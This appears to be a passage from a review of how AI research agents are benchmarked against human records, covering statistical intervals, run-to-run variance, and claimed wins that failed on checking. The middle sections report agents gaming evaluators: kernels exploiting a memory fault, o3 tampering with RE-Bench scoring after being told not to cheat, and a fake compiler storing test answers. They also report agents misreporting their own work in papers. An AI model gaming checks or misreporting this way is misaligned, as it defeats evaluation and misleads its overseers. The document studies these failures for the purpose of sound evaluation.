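p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.25 ± 0.30,

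or −5% to 55%, although a win rate can't be negative. For an agent with no wins, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never win. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller benchmarks.

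Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval somewhat too wide and recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval, which is a different approximation. Wilson's interval for two wins out of eight is 7% to 59%. For an agent with no wins on MLRC-Bench's seven competitions, it is 0% to 35%, so that result is compatible with winning a third of similar competitions.

Larger benchmarks give much narrower intervals. Wilson's method gives 11% to 27% for the 16 wins on NatureBench's 90 tasks, and 78% to 91% for the 86 wins on REE's 100 problems.

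None of these intervals covers every source of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues chose their eight problems deliberately rather than at random. The intervals also don't show how much of the result depends on the choice of problems and how much on luck within each run.

### Ties and related problems

Results are clearer when wins, ties and losses are reported separately, with a mark on any tie that an agent could get by returning the starting program unchanged. Counting each tie as half a win raises AlphaResearch's result from 25% to 37.5%, but both tied runs started at the reference value. An agent that returned every starting program unchanged would also have tied on those two problems, and would have scored 12.5% under this rule.

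An agent that writes a good program for packing 26 circles will probably also do well with 32, so the two wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Counting them as one problem gives one win out of seven. The two convolution problems are also closely related, since they differ mainly in whether the function may be negative. Counting them as one too gives one win out of six (17%), with a Wilson interval of 3% to 56%.

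Merging the problems in a group is crude, because it needs a further rule for when the agent wins one problem and loses another. Statisticians more often keep the problems separate and widen the interval to allow for correlation within groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual version of this correction still gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ.

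### Some agent, the best agent and the average agent

When a benchmark tests many agents, "AI beat the human reference on five of six tasks" can mean several things. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 11 agents, each combining one of seven models with one of two harnesses. Each of the six tasks covers one part of building an AI system. The agent starts from minimal code, works for 4 to 12 hours without internet access, and competes with established human-built software or training recipes on the same hardware.

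| Task | Human reference | Reference's score | Claude Opus 5.5's score | Agents that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 4 |
| Prepare a model for reinforcement learning (accuracy) | PRISM recipe | 0.175 | 0.319 | 3 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (share of tasks solved) | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0 |
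| Serve a large model to users (simulated income per processor-hour) | SGLang | $8.18 | $11.52 | 2 |
| Build a coding harness (mean score) | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1 |
| Run 28 models on a cluster (speed and completion) | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 2 |

Three different statements follow from these results:

- At least one agent beat the human reference on five of the six tasks.
- The best agent, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, won five tasks.
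- The average agent won 1.1 tasks, since the 11 agents had 12 wins in 66 attempts (18%). Six of the agents won none.

The counts for "at least one agent" and "the best agent" are equal only because Opus 5.5 won every task that any agent won. Without it, at least one agent would still have won each of four tasks, but the best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, would have won only three. The average would have been 0.7.

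Testing more agents can only raise the number of tasks that at least one of them wins. That number is useful to someone who can run all the agents and identify the best result, but someone who has to choose one agent in advance needs that agent's win rate. Even the best agent's win count may slightly overstate its ability, because picking the top agent out of 11 favours one that was lucky.

Some of the 12 wins were also very close. Zhou and colleagues consider two of the three wins over PRISM statistical ties. Opus 5.5 beat Claude Code by 0.030 only because its harness fixed one more bug, which was worth 0.067.

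The narrow loss to Miles is even less meaningful. The score averages the success rates on two test sets, one with 73 tasks and one with 100. The printed rates imply that Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 90 of the 173 tasks. Opus 5.5 scored lower only because the two sets have equal weight, so a task in the smaller set counts for more.

Zhou and colleagues divide the agent's score by the human score on each of the six tasks and average the ratios to get a Singularity-Index. Failed submissions count as zero. Opus 5.5's index is 1.25, but its median ratio is 1.11, because a ratio of 1.82 on the task with PRISM raises the mean. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the human score on half the tasks, but its index is 0.97 because its losses were larger than its wins.

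### Two benchmarks behind half of an average

A few large gains can raise a mean substantially. *Automating ML for Science* reports a mean gain of 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 across 20 scientific benchmarks. More than half of that mean came from gains of 64.4% on PFDelta, which involves predicting flows in power grids, and 46.4% on Mars-Bench, which involves analysing images of Mars.

The table gives each agent's gains. The medians and the means without those two benchmarks are recalculated from the printed results.

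| Agent | Mean gain | Median gain | Mean without PFDelta and Mars-Bench | Benchmarks improved | Best of the four agents on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 19 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 16 | 2 |

Opus leads on the mean, while Sonnet leads on every other measure in the table. Gemini is well ahead of GPT-5.4 on the mean but behind it on the median and on the number of benchmarks improved.

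The mean also depends on how the researchers express a gain. PFDelta's score is an error, and Opus reduced it by 64.4%. The Singularity-Index would divide the old error by the new one, which gives a ratio of 2.81, or a gain of 181%. Using that formula for PFDelta alone would raise Opus's mean from 10.4% to about 16%, without changing its median. TasteVal partly avoids this dependence by taking the geometric mean of its compute multipliers.

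The median isn't the better measure for every purpose, though. On PFDelta, Opus found a better objective for training the model, which may be worth more to a field than small gains on ten other benchmarks. The median would not show this. Reporting both the average and the median, along with the individual results, lets readers see whether a high average reflects steady gains or a few large ones.

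### One scale for agents and tasks

A win rate treats every task as equally hard. Mang and colleagues also fit the FrontierCS 2 results with a statistical model that gives each agent a strength and each task a difficulty on the same scale. AtCoder's contest ratings similarly account for the strength of the competitors.

In the basic form of the model, the chance that an agent of strength s beats the human reference on a metric of difficulty d is

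1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)/10)).

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its strength equals the difficulty. The chance rises to 73% when its strength is ten points above the difficulty and 88% when it is twenty points above, and falls to 27% when it is ten points below. Ten points equal one logit, the usual unit in such models, so each ten-point gain in strength multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

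A win on FrontierCS 2 requires beating the reference on every metric, so winning a task with several metrics is harder than beating the reference on any one of them. If a task has two metrics and an agent has a 73% chance of beating the reference on each, its chance of winning the task is only about 53% if the two are independent. The difficulty of a whole task is the strength an agent would need to win it half the time.

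The full model adds a random amount to the agent's strength in each run, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a run one standard deviation below average, an agent with a ten-point advantage has a 26% chance of winning on a metric. Averaged over all runs, its chance is about 65%, compared with 73% without the random amount. Because each agent ran each task only once, luck can't be separated from how well the task suited the agent.

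The model also uses the individual metrics and how far the final score was from the reference's, both of which the win rate discards. For example, GPT-6 Astra's run on SVG-EAR gets credit for beating the authors' code on speed even though it lost on image quality.

The index adds little when ranking agents, because Mang and colleagues report that it puts them in almost the same order as the win rate does. This is to be expected when every agent attempts the same tasks, since the simplest model of this kind then ranks agents only by how many tasks they win. The index should be more useful when agents have attempted different tasks, because an agent with a low win rate on hard tasks can be stronger than one with a high win rate on easy tasks.

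A score of 30 means that an agent is 30 points above Kimi K2.7, the scale's zero point, not 30 points better than people. The human references affect scores only through the difficulties of the tasks. The median task's difficulty is about equal to Opus 5.5's score, which fits that agent's win rate of 58%. The difficulties of the 16 tasks that no agent won are especially uncertain. These tasks are hard, but how hard can't be determined from the results, so the estimates rely on an assumption about how widely difficulties vary.

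### How much changes when an agent runs again

Most agents in these benchmarks ran only once per problem. *Automating ML for Science* repeated Opus's runs on six of its 20 benchmarks, and the gains were similar across runs on five of them. On the sixth, PFDelta, the four runs gave gains of 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%, because Opus found the better training objective in only two of them. If the main results had used the 29% run, Opus's mean over the 20 benchmarks would have been 8.7%, below Sonnet's.

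*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 32 tasks that involve speeding up scientific programs, and scores them by the average share of running time they save. It measures savings against the program supplied with each task, not a human's attempt to improve it, so the benchmark compares agents only with one another.

When Liu and colleagues scored the same finished programs again, the overall score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Most programs' timings changed little, but 10 of 173 programs switched between correct and incorrect, often because their numerical errors were close to the permitted limit. New runs by the same agent varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. These two agents scored 47.2 and 45.2 in the main results, so their order could easily reverse in another run.

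An overall score can also stay stable while individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on the same 32 test cases. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but it passed only 15 of the cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its success rate was therefore 47% if it had to pass in all five runs and 97% if one pass was enough.

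In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found similar variation on four scientific tasks. They ran each of several hundred agent configurations five times per task. In 42% of cases, only some of the five runs finished in time. They conclude that a reliable comparison needs about five runs. Their agents used fairly small models and had at most 20 minutes, so the figure may differ for stronger agents with more time.

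The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair problems with right-or-wrong answers. The score of a single pass through all 500 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which pass they chose. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis of this kind of data, in which detecting a gain of two points takes about nine passes and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

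Benchmarks with fewer problems are noisier. Suppose an agent always wins on 20 of 48 problems, never wins on 12, and has an even chance on the other 16. It will win on 28 on average, with a standard deviation of √(16 × 0.25) = 2. In about one run in five, it would win on fewer than 26 problems or more than 30.

Settings can affect a comparison as much as luck does. On Singularity-Bench's task of serving a large model, Opus 5.5 beat SGLang at the medium, extra-high and maximum reasoning settings but lost at low and high. Each setting had only one run, and the income mostly reflected how long the agent kept working. One of Opus 5.5's five wins therefore depended on the reasoning setting, and no setting is obviously the right one to use.

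### Comparing agents problem by problem

When two agents attempt the same problems, comparing them problem by problem removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. When counting wins and losses, only the problems where their results differ matter.

Suppose one agent wins 28 of 48 tasks and another wins 22. If the first wins every task the second wins, their results differ on only six tasks, all won by the first. Two equally good agents would split six tasks that unevenly only about 3% of the time. But if the first wins 16 tasks that the second loses, and the second wins 10 that the first loses, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The win rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each task to tell the two cases apart.

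The same method shows how close Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are on the 20 scientific benchmarks. Sonnet had the larger gain on 11 and Opus on nine.

When comparing scores instead of wins, researchers can resample the problems. Liu and colleagues drew 32 tasks at random from their 32, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between each pair of agents. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of each pair's differences as an interval. Of the 120 pairs among their 16 agents, 64 had intervals that excluded zero. Below the top two agents, no agent could be distinguished from the next one in the ranking. The intervals leave out variation between runs, so even fewer pairs may be distinguishable.

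### What a report should state

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, a calculation beforehand of how many runs the expected difference requires, and success rates for both "at least one run" and "every run". Comparisons with people need some further information. At the least, a report should give:

- the agent's score, the human reference and the starting score on every problem
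- the numbers of wins, ties and losses, with the rule for each
- an interval for the win rate, and a note on which problems are closely related
- the median margin next to the mean
- each agent's own results, not only the best result from any agent
- the number of runs, how the researchers chose the one that counts, and the budget and settings for each
- what happened to runs that failed or that a provider stopped

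How a benchmark counts stopped runs can change a result considerably. On Accelerate Bench, Anthropic's safety system stopped Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks. Its score is 59.4% if those runs count as zero, 65.6% if they are left out, and 65.2% if Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on those tasks are used instead. FrontierCS 2 counts stopped runs as losses, while TasteVal left out the task that Opus 5.5 refused, so the same refusal lowers an agent's result on FrontierCS 2 but not on TasteVal.

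## Wins that did not survive checking

A win rate is accurate only if each win is real. Since early 2025, researchers have overturned or reduced several reported wins by AI systems. In these cases, the evaluator was faulty, someone had already found the solution, a simpler method did as well, or the program worked only on the tests the agent could see.

### Fast programs that avoided the correctness check

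On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels. These small programs carry out calculations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's processors. The human reference was PyTorch's own version of each calculation. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the agent's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford. The median speed-up on those 186 tasks was 1.52x, and some kernels appeared to be at least 50 times as fast.

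Sakana AI also published the kernels. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined them and found that some avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in the evaluator. Sakana AI had confirmed the fault by 24 February, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

*EvoEngineer* (2025) re-tests the released kernels for KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks and repeats the whole procedure with the fault fixed.

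| | Original report | Released kernels, re-tested | New kernels, fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over PyTorch | 63 | 22 | 49 |
| Median speed-up, all tasks | 1.13x | 0.82x | 1.10x |

About two-thirds of the original wins disappeared in the re-test. Part of that drop may come from differences in setup, because Sakana AI hadn't published its original evaluation script or said which version of Nvidia's software it used. The re-test suggests that the agent could beat PyTorch on many tasks without the fault.

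Even 49 wins may be too many, because the repeat used KernelBench's own evaluation method, which also had loopholes. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved agent on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49x. On some flawed tasks, the correct output hardly varied between tests, or part of the calculation was redundant, so a kernel could skip work and still pass.

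The researchers then built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under several conditions. Their agent still beat PyTorch on it, by up to 2.5x. Some kernels for simple operations did worse with input sizes the agent hadn't optimised for, but those for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept their advantage.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also explains how to spot suspicious results by estimating the shortest time in which the hardware could finish a calculation. Real kernels should take longer, so one that seems to reach this limit needs a closer look.

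### Score-gaming on RE-Bench

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour on RE-Bench. Some submissions returned the answer that the evaluator had already calculated for comparison, and others interfered with the timing or the comparison. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, another set of METR's tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, including every run on one task.

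METR found these cases by looking for implausibly high scores and reading the code behind them. It then read every run on the three groups of tasks where this had turned up exploits, and found many more failed attempts at exploits. METR also had a language model read the transcripts. On a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search for high scores found three exploits and the language model found four, but both methods found only two of these.

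After METR added instructions to one task's prompt, such as not to cheat, o3 still planned to exploit the evaluator in most runs. It also seemed to recognise what it was doing, answering no all ten times METR asked whether one of these plans matched the user's intention. METR knows of only one comparable case among the human experts, who earned more for higher scores. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few people used them.

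METR excludes the successful exploits it finds from its reported scores, so they don't affect RE-Bench's comparisons with people, although METR may have missed some.

A better remedy is to keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. Agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring program, which may have given them ideas for exploits. FrontierCS 2's sealed judge prevents this. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) also uses an isolated evaluator, for 26 long engineering tasks. The researchers checked all 2,912 runs and found attempts to exploit the task or its evaluator in 38 (1.3%). Tampering with the evaluator never raised a score, but eight runs earned points by exploiting weaknesses in the tasks themselves. The researchers set those scores to zero, which didn't change any model's rank. The models and tasks differ from METR's, so isolation may explain only part of the drop from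 30% to 1.3%.

### Solutions that were already in the literature

A correct result may not be a win if the human reference is wrong. The best-known example involves the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Most need a proof rather than a higher score, but a claim to have solved one first can fail for the same reason as a claim to have beaten a record.

In October 2025, the OpenAI mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts and the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant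 only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that contained solutions. The Decoder reports that the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

The work was still useful as a literature search. Correcting the claim didn't require re-running anything, because the person who maintained the list could explain what its labels meant.

The same mistake happened again two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to solve Problem 333 and posted the proof on Christmas morning. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

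Checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the result is new, and neither does a ban on web search like NatureBench's. The risk of mistaking an old result for a new one is large for obscure problems. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Using Gemini, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. If it had counted every correct solution as a first, more than two-thirds of its wins would have been false.

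The risk is smaller for famous problems, because a published solution would be hard to overlook. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians confirmed that the disproof was correct and commented on it in a companion paper. People improved on the result within weeks.

Adamczewski and Bloom have since turned the list into a benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, based on their difficulty and mathematical interest. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Because every system attempts the same problems, the results include the failures that announcements of single solutions leave out.

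References for numerical records can go wrong in the same way, as AlphaResearchComp's did for MSTD.

### Wins that simple sampling also gets

When an agent such as AlphaEvolve beats a record, it's tempting to credit its evolutionary search, in which the model builds new programs from successful earlier ones. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether this search was necessary. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods:

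- **Independent sampling.** The model writes many programs from the same prompt, and the researchers keep the best one.
- **Sequential sampling.** The model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random selection of those that ran and writes another batch. Programs with better scores are no more likely to be in the selection.

All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts, which contained little expert advice, and a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows six of the problems, with the human records from before AlphaEvolve. The uncertainty inequality concerns how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be.

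| Problem | Better | Human record | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.510 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Distance ratio (squared) | Lower | 12.89 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
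| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve beat the human record on four of these six problems, sequential sampling beat it on three, and independent sampling beat it on two. Across all nine problems, sequential sampling had four wins, two ties and three losses against ShinkaEvolve, while independent sampling had two wins, two ties and five losses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a second run could change some of these results.

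How people set up a problem can matter more than the search. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the uncertainty inequality by hand to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. That improvement is more than ten times as large as the one from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

Advice in the prompt may also help. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known value and suggests where to place large and small circles. The agent reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure, since a split this favourable to the standard prompt would happen by chance one time in five.

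The search method can still matter. On the first autocorrelation inequality, gpt-oss-120b beat the human record only when it built on earlier solutions. Gideoni and colleagues' findings didn't hold in that much larger experiment, although the team expects them to hold at larger budgets.

Results also depend on the choice of model. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares models under the same search procedure and budget. Models that were better at solving a task without search generally achieved better final results, but some models with similar initial ability achieved very different ones.

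The records hold up under this kind of check, but the explanation for the win may not, and that explanation matters to anyone choosing an agent for a new problem.

### Programs that fit only the visible tests

Cole and colleagues scored each final submission on 21 of OWE-Bench's tasks, using both the cases the agent had been given and hidden ones. Across 14 models, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable.

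Not all of this drop is overfitting, because on two tasks the hidden cases deliberately come from different machines or regions. Without those tasks, the average drop is 12 points. On five of the nine tasks where the researchers drew both sets of cases in the same way, the drop was at most 3.1 points. However, one in seven submissions on the software tasks passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones.

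When asked to predict their hidden scores, the agents overestimated them by 21 points on average. When agents got another hour to continue finished runs on two tasks, those told to validate every change scored no better than the others, probably because they checked against the same visible cases.

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the hidden cases as on the visible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose scores dropped by 35 points on the hidden cases, moving it from fifth place to eighth.

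The drop in score from visible to hidden tests can be larger when the hidden tests combine features that the visible ones test separately. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but Claude Code's scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Scores fell most on the largest programs. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests.

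*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that 46.8% of optimisations on ALE-Bench problems and 73.8% on KernelBench raised the visible score without improving the held-out one. The overall share rose with longer runs, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but some may be ordinary overfitting or luck.

Agents' and people's programs should be compared on the same held-out tests. Subtracting a typical drop from the agent's score alone would be unfair, because a human program tuned on the visible cases may lose points too. Wins on ALE-Bench's original hidden inputs and on FrontierCS 2 meet this standard. Gideoni and colleagues' own ALE-Bench results do not, since both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten lite problems, but only on the public tests.

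### Questions to ask about a new claim

The first four questions help establish whether the agent won at all. The last two concern what deserves the credit.

1. Is the score possible? Compare it with any proven limit, or with the shortest time the hardware would allow.
2. Was the human reference the best result known on the date of the claim? Look for recent papers and older work under other names, and ask a specialist.
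3. Did the agent's program and the human one run on the same tests, and were those tests hidden from the agent?
4. Has anyone outside the team checked the submission with a separately written evaluator? If the team hasn't released it, nobody can.
5. What did people supply, including the starting program, the hints in the prompt and the formulation of the problem?
6. How well does the same model do with simple repeated sampling, given the same prompt and budget?

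## Why agents win some problems and lose more

An agent can beat the human record on two problems and fall short on most of the others, even when every result holds up when checked. Some explanations concern the comparison itself and would apply equally to a person, while others concern how agents work. These explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of better models and larger budgets.

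### One attempt against the best of many

A mathematical record or the winning score in a contest is the best of many people's attempts. Suppose that k people each make one attempt at a problem and that an agent is exactly as good as each of them. All k + 1 scores are then equally likely to be the highest, so the agent beats everyone with probability

1 / (k + 1).

An agent that is as good as each of three people has a 25% chance of beating all of them on a problem, which averages two wins in eight. AlphaResearch's two wins in eight therefore don't show that it was worse than an individual researcher. If an agent makes m attempts of the same quality and keeps the best one, it beats all k people with probability m / (m + k).

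| People who tried | One attempt by the agent | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 50 | 2% | 17% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. It still works if a problem is hard for everyone, because that lowers all the scores together. But researchers read one another's papers and can build on years of earlier work. A record that several people improved in turn is probably better than the best of the same number of separate attempts, which lowers the agent's chance of beating it. The agent may have learned from the same papers in training, which would raise its chance.

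An agent's attempts also tend to resemble one another, so ten of them help less than ten independent attempts would. Repeated attempts do still help: on the contest-style problems in the first version of FrontierCS, Mang and colleagues found that taking the best of five attempts raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 29 to 52.

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough test because it reports how many human methods compete for each record. Six agents each attempted six machine-learning tasks, once with a collection of published papers and code and once without, for a total of 12 results per task. Each agent had up to 24 hours on one processor and up to ten submissions, of which the best counted.

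| Task | Human methods (k) | 1 / (k + 1) | Agent results that matched or beat the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in text | 24 | 4.0% | 8 of 12 |
| Predicting links between proteins | 27 | 3.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 44 | 2.2% | 1 of 12 |
| Forecasting weather data | 75 | 1.3% | 1 of 12 |
| Forecasting data from electrical transformers | 76 | 1.3% | 0 of 12 |
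| Sorting research papers by subject | 81 | 1.2% | 0 of 12 |

If each agent had made one attempt as good as a typical human entry, about 1.6 of the 72 results would have reached the record. If each had made ten independent attempts of that quality, about 13 would have. Ten results actually reached it, which is between these figures, so the agents may have been about as good as a typical entrant.

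The number of competitors doesn't explain where agents succeeded, though. Eight of the ten successes were on the emotion task. The protein task had almost as few human entries, but the best agent there was 15% below the record.

If agents lost mainly because many people had already tried the same problems, larger budgets would help a lot, as long as the extra attempts differed from each other. Better models would win first on problems that few people had tried, as Sander's agent did at neglected circle-packing sizes.

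### Meeting every condition at once

Strict rules like FrontierCS 2's also produce losses. Suppose that a win requires meeting five conditions and that an agent meets each one 90% of the time. If the conditions are independent, it meets all five with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

An agent that must meet five conditions to win, and meets each one 90% of the time, would win about 60% of runs if its failures were independent. It would win 90% if all its failures happened in the same runs, and only 50% if no two happened in the same run. Trade-offs, such as the one between speed and image quality on SVG-EAR, push the win rate towards 50%.

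*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this kind of rule much further. Its tasks have no single score. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents were given the conditions in advance, and each wrote a paper on every problem. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions for its problem.

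The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, came closer than that result suggests. It met 97.8% of the conditions on honest reporting and 83.6% of those on the research itself. An agent with an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each of 20 research conditions would meet all 20 only 2.8% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientists' success conditions, Astra passed that part of the assessment on 4 of its 15 papers instead of none.

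These figures are hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. In addition, no scientists wrote papers under the same rules, so nobody knows how often a person would meet every condition.

For most of the other agents, inaccurate reporting is a bigger problem than the strict rule. Of the 135 papers, 114 broke at least one condition on honest reporting. The most common faults were papers that didn't match their code and numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

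A joint rule also can't explain losses where each problem has only one score, as in AlphaResearchComp. Where such a rule does apply, win rates should rise slowly at first and then quickly as models improve. With five conditions, raising the chance of meeting each one from 50% to 70% lifts the win rate only from 3% to 17%, while raising that chance from 90% to 99% lifts the win rate from 59% to 95%. A larger budget helps mainly if the agent can tell which condition it hasn't met.

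### Problems with no room for a win

No agent can beat a record that is already optimal. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) tested the same model on operations research problems with and without a known optimum. Operations research is the study of decisions such as how much stock to order, which job a server should do next, or which products a shop should offer.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol got one prompt describing a class of problems and the range of their parameters. It could use up to an hour of computing to test ideas and had to return a single algorithm for the whole class. Baek ran this algorithm on test cases from recent papers and compared it, case by case, with the best method those papers had evaluated.

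| Class of problems | Cases | Best human reference | Model's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock with fixed delivery times | 19 | Exact optimum for 6, tuned rules for 13 | +1.27% |
| Stock with random delivery times | 7 | Tuned rule | +0.60% |
| Stock from two suppliers | 6 | Exact optimum | −0.03% |
| Stock for a warehouse and its stores | 2 | Tuned rule | +11.21% |
| Two small types of queueing network | 7 | Exact optimum | 0.00% |
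| Larger queueing networks | 6 | Neural network trained for each case | +5.00% |
| Choice of products, three classes | 3,393 | Best of several methods | 0.00% |

The model tied the reference almost exactly wherever the reference was the exact optimum. It beat the reference on average in every class of stock and queueing problems where the optimum was out of reach for at least some cases. Baek also confirmed that the reference was optimal on 628 of the product problems, which, with 19 stock and queueing cases, makes at least 647 cases where a tie was the best possible result. The model would look weak on these cases if a benchmark counted only improvements as wins, but it would get nearly full marks if ties counted as successes.

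A lack of room for improvement explains some ties, but not all of them, and it doesn't explain losses. None of the three agents that Yu and colleagues tried improved on the starting value for MSTD, although a better set was already in the literature. Where a record is optimal, better models and larger budgets will at most turn losses into ties.

### Refining known designs

A search that improves a solution step by step, as AlphaEvolve's does, may miss a better one with a different structure.

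To measure how far agents depart from existing methods, Yang and colleagues collected 327 human methods for their six tasks. They divided the methods for each task into modules, such as the step that combines several models' predictions, and listed the choices people had made for each module. Language models drafted these lists and human experts reviewed them. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ.

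| Distance from an agent's method to the nearest human one | Share of agents' methods |
|---|---|
| 0 modules | 45.3% |
| 1 module | 28.4% |
| 2 or more modules | 23.1% |
| Doesn't fit the modules | 3.2% |

Departing further from human designs rarely improved results. None of the 23 methods that didn't fit the modules ranked in the top quarter for its task. MLEvolve, an agent using GPT-5.5, departed furthest from human designs and ranked last overall. OpenAI's Codex, using the same model, stayed closer to them and ranked just above MLEvolve. But on the weather task, the best method differed from every human method in at least three modules and beat the human record.

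These distances have no human equivalent because Yang and colleagues built the modules from the human methods, so those methods fit the modules automatically. Researchers could get a comparable human measure by leaving out each human method in turn and measuring its distance from the rest. Many human methods would probably be close to earlier ones too, as most of the experts' submissions on TasteVal were.

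In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve one component of a machine-learning system in each of 140 tasks. The agents could see the full code of the best human methods but couldn't make the model larger or change the evaluator. The best human methods scored 42.6 on average, while the top agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 with its first design and 36.0 after up to three tests. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had seen and presented the result as new.

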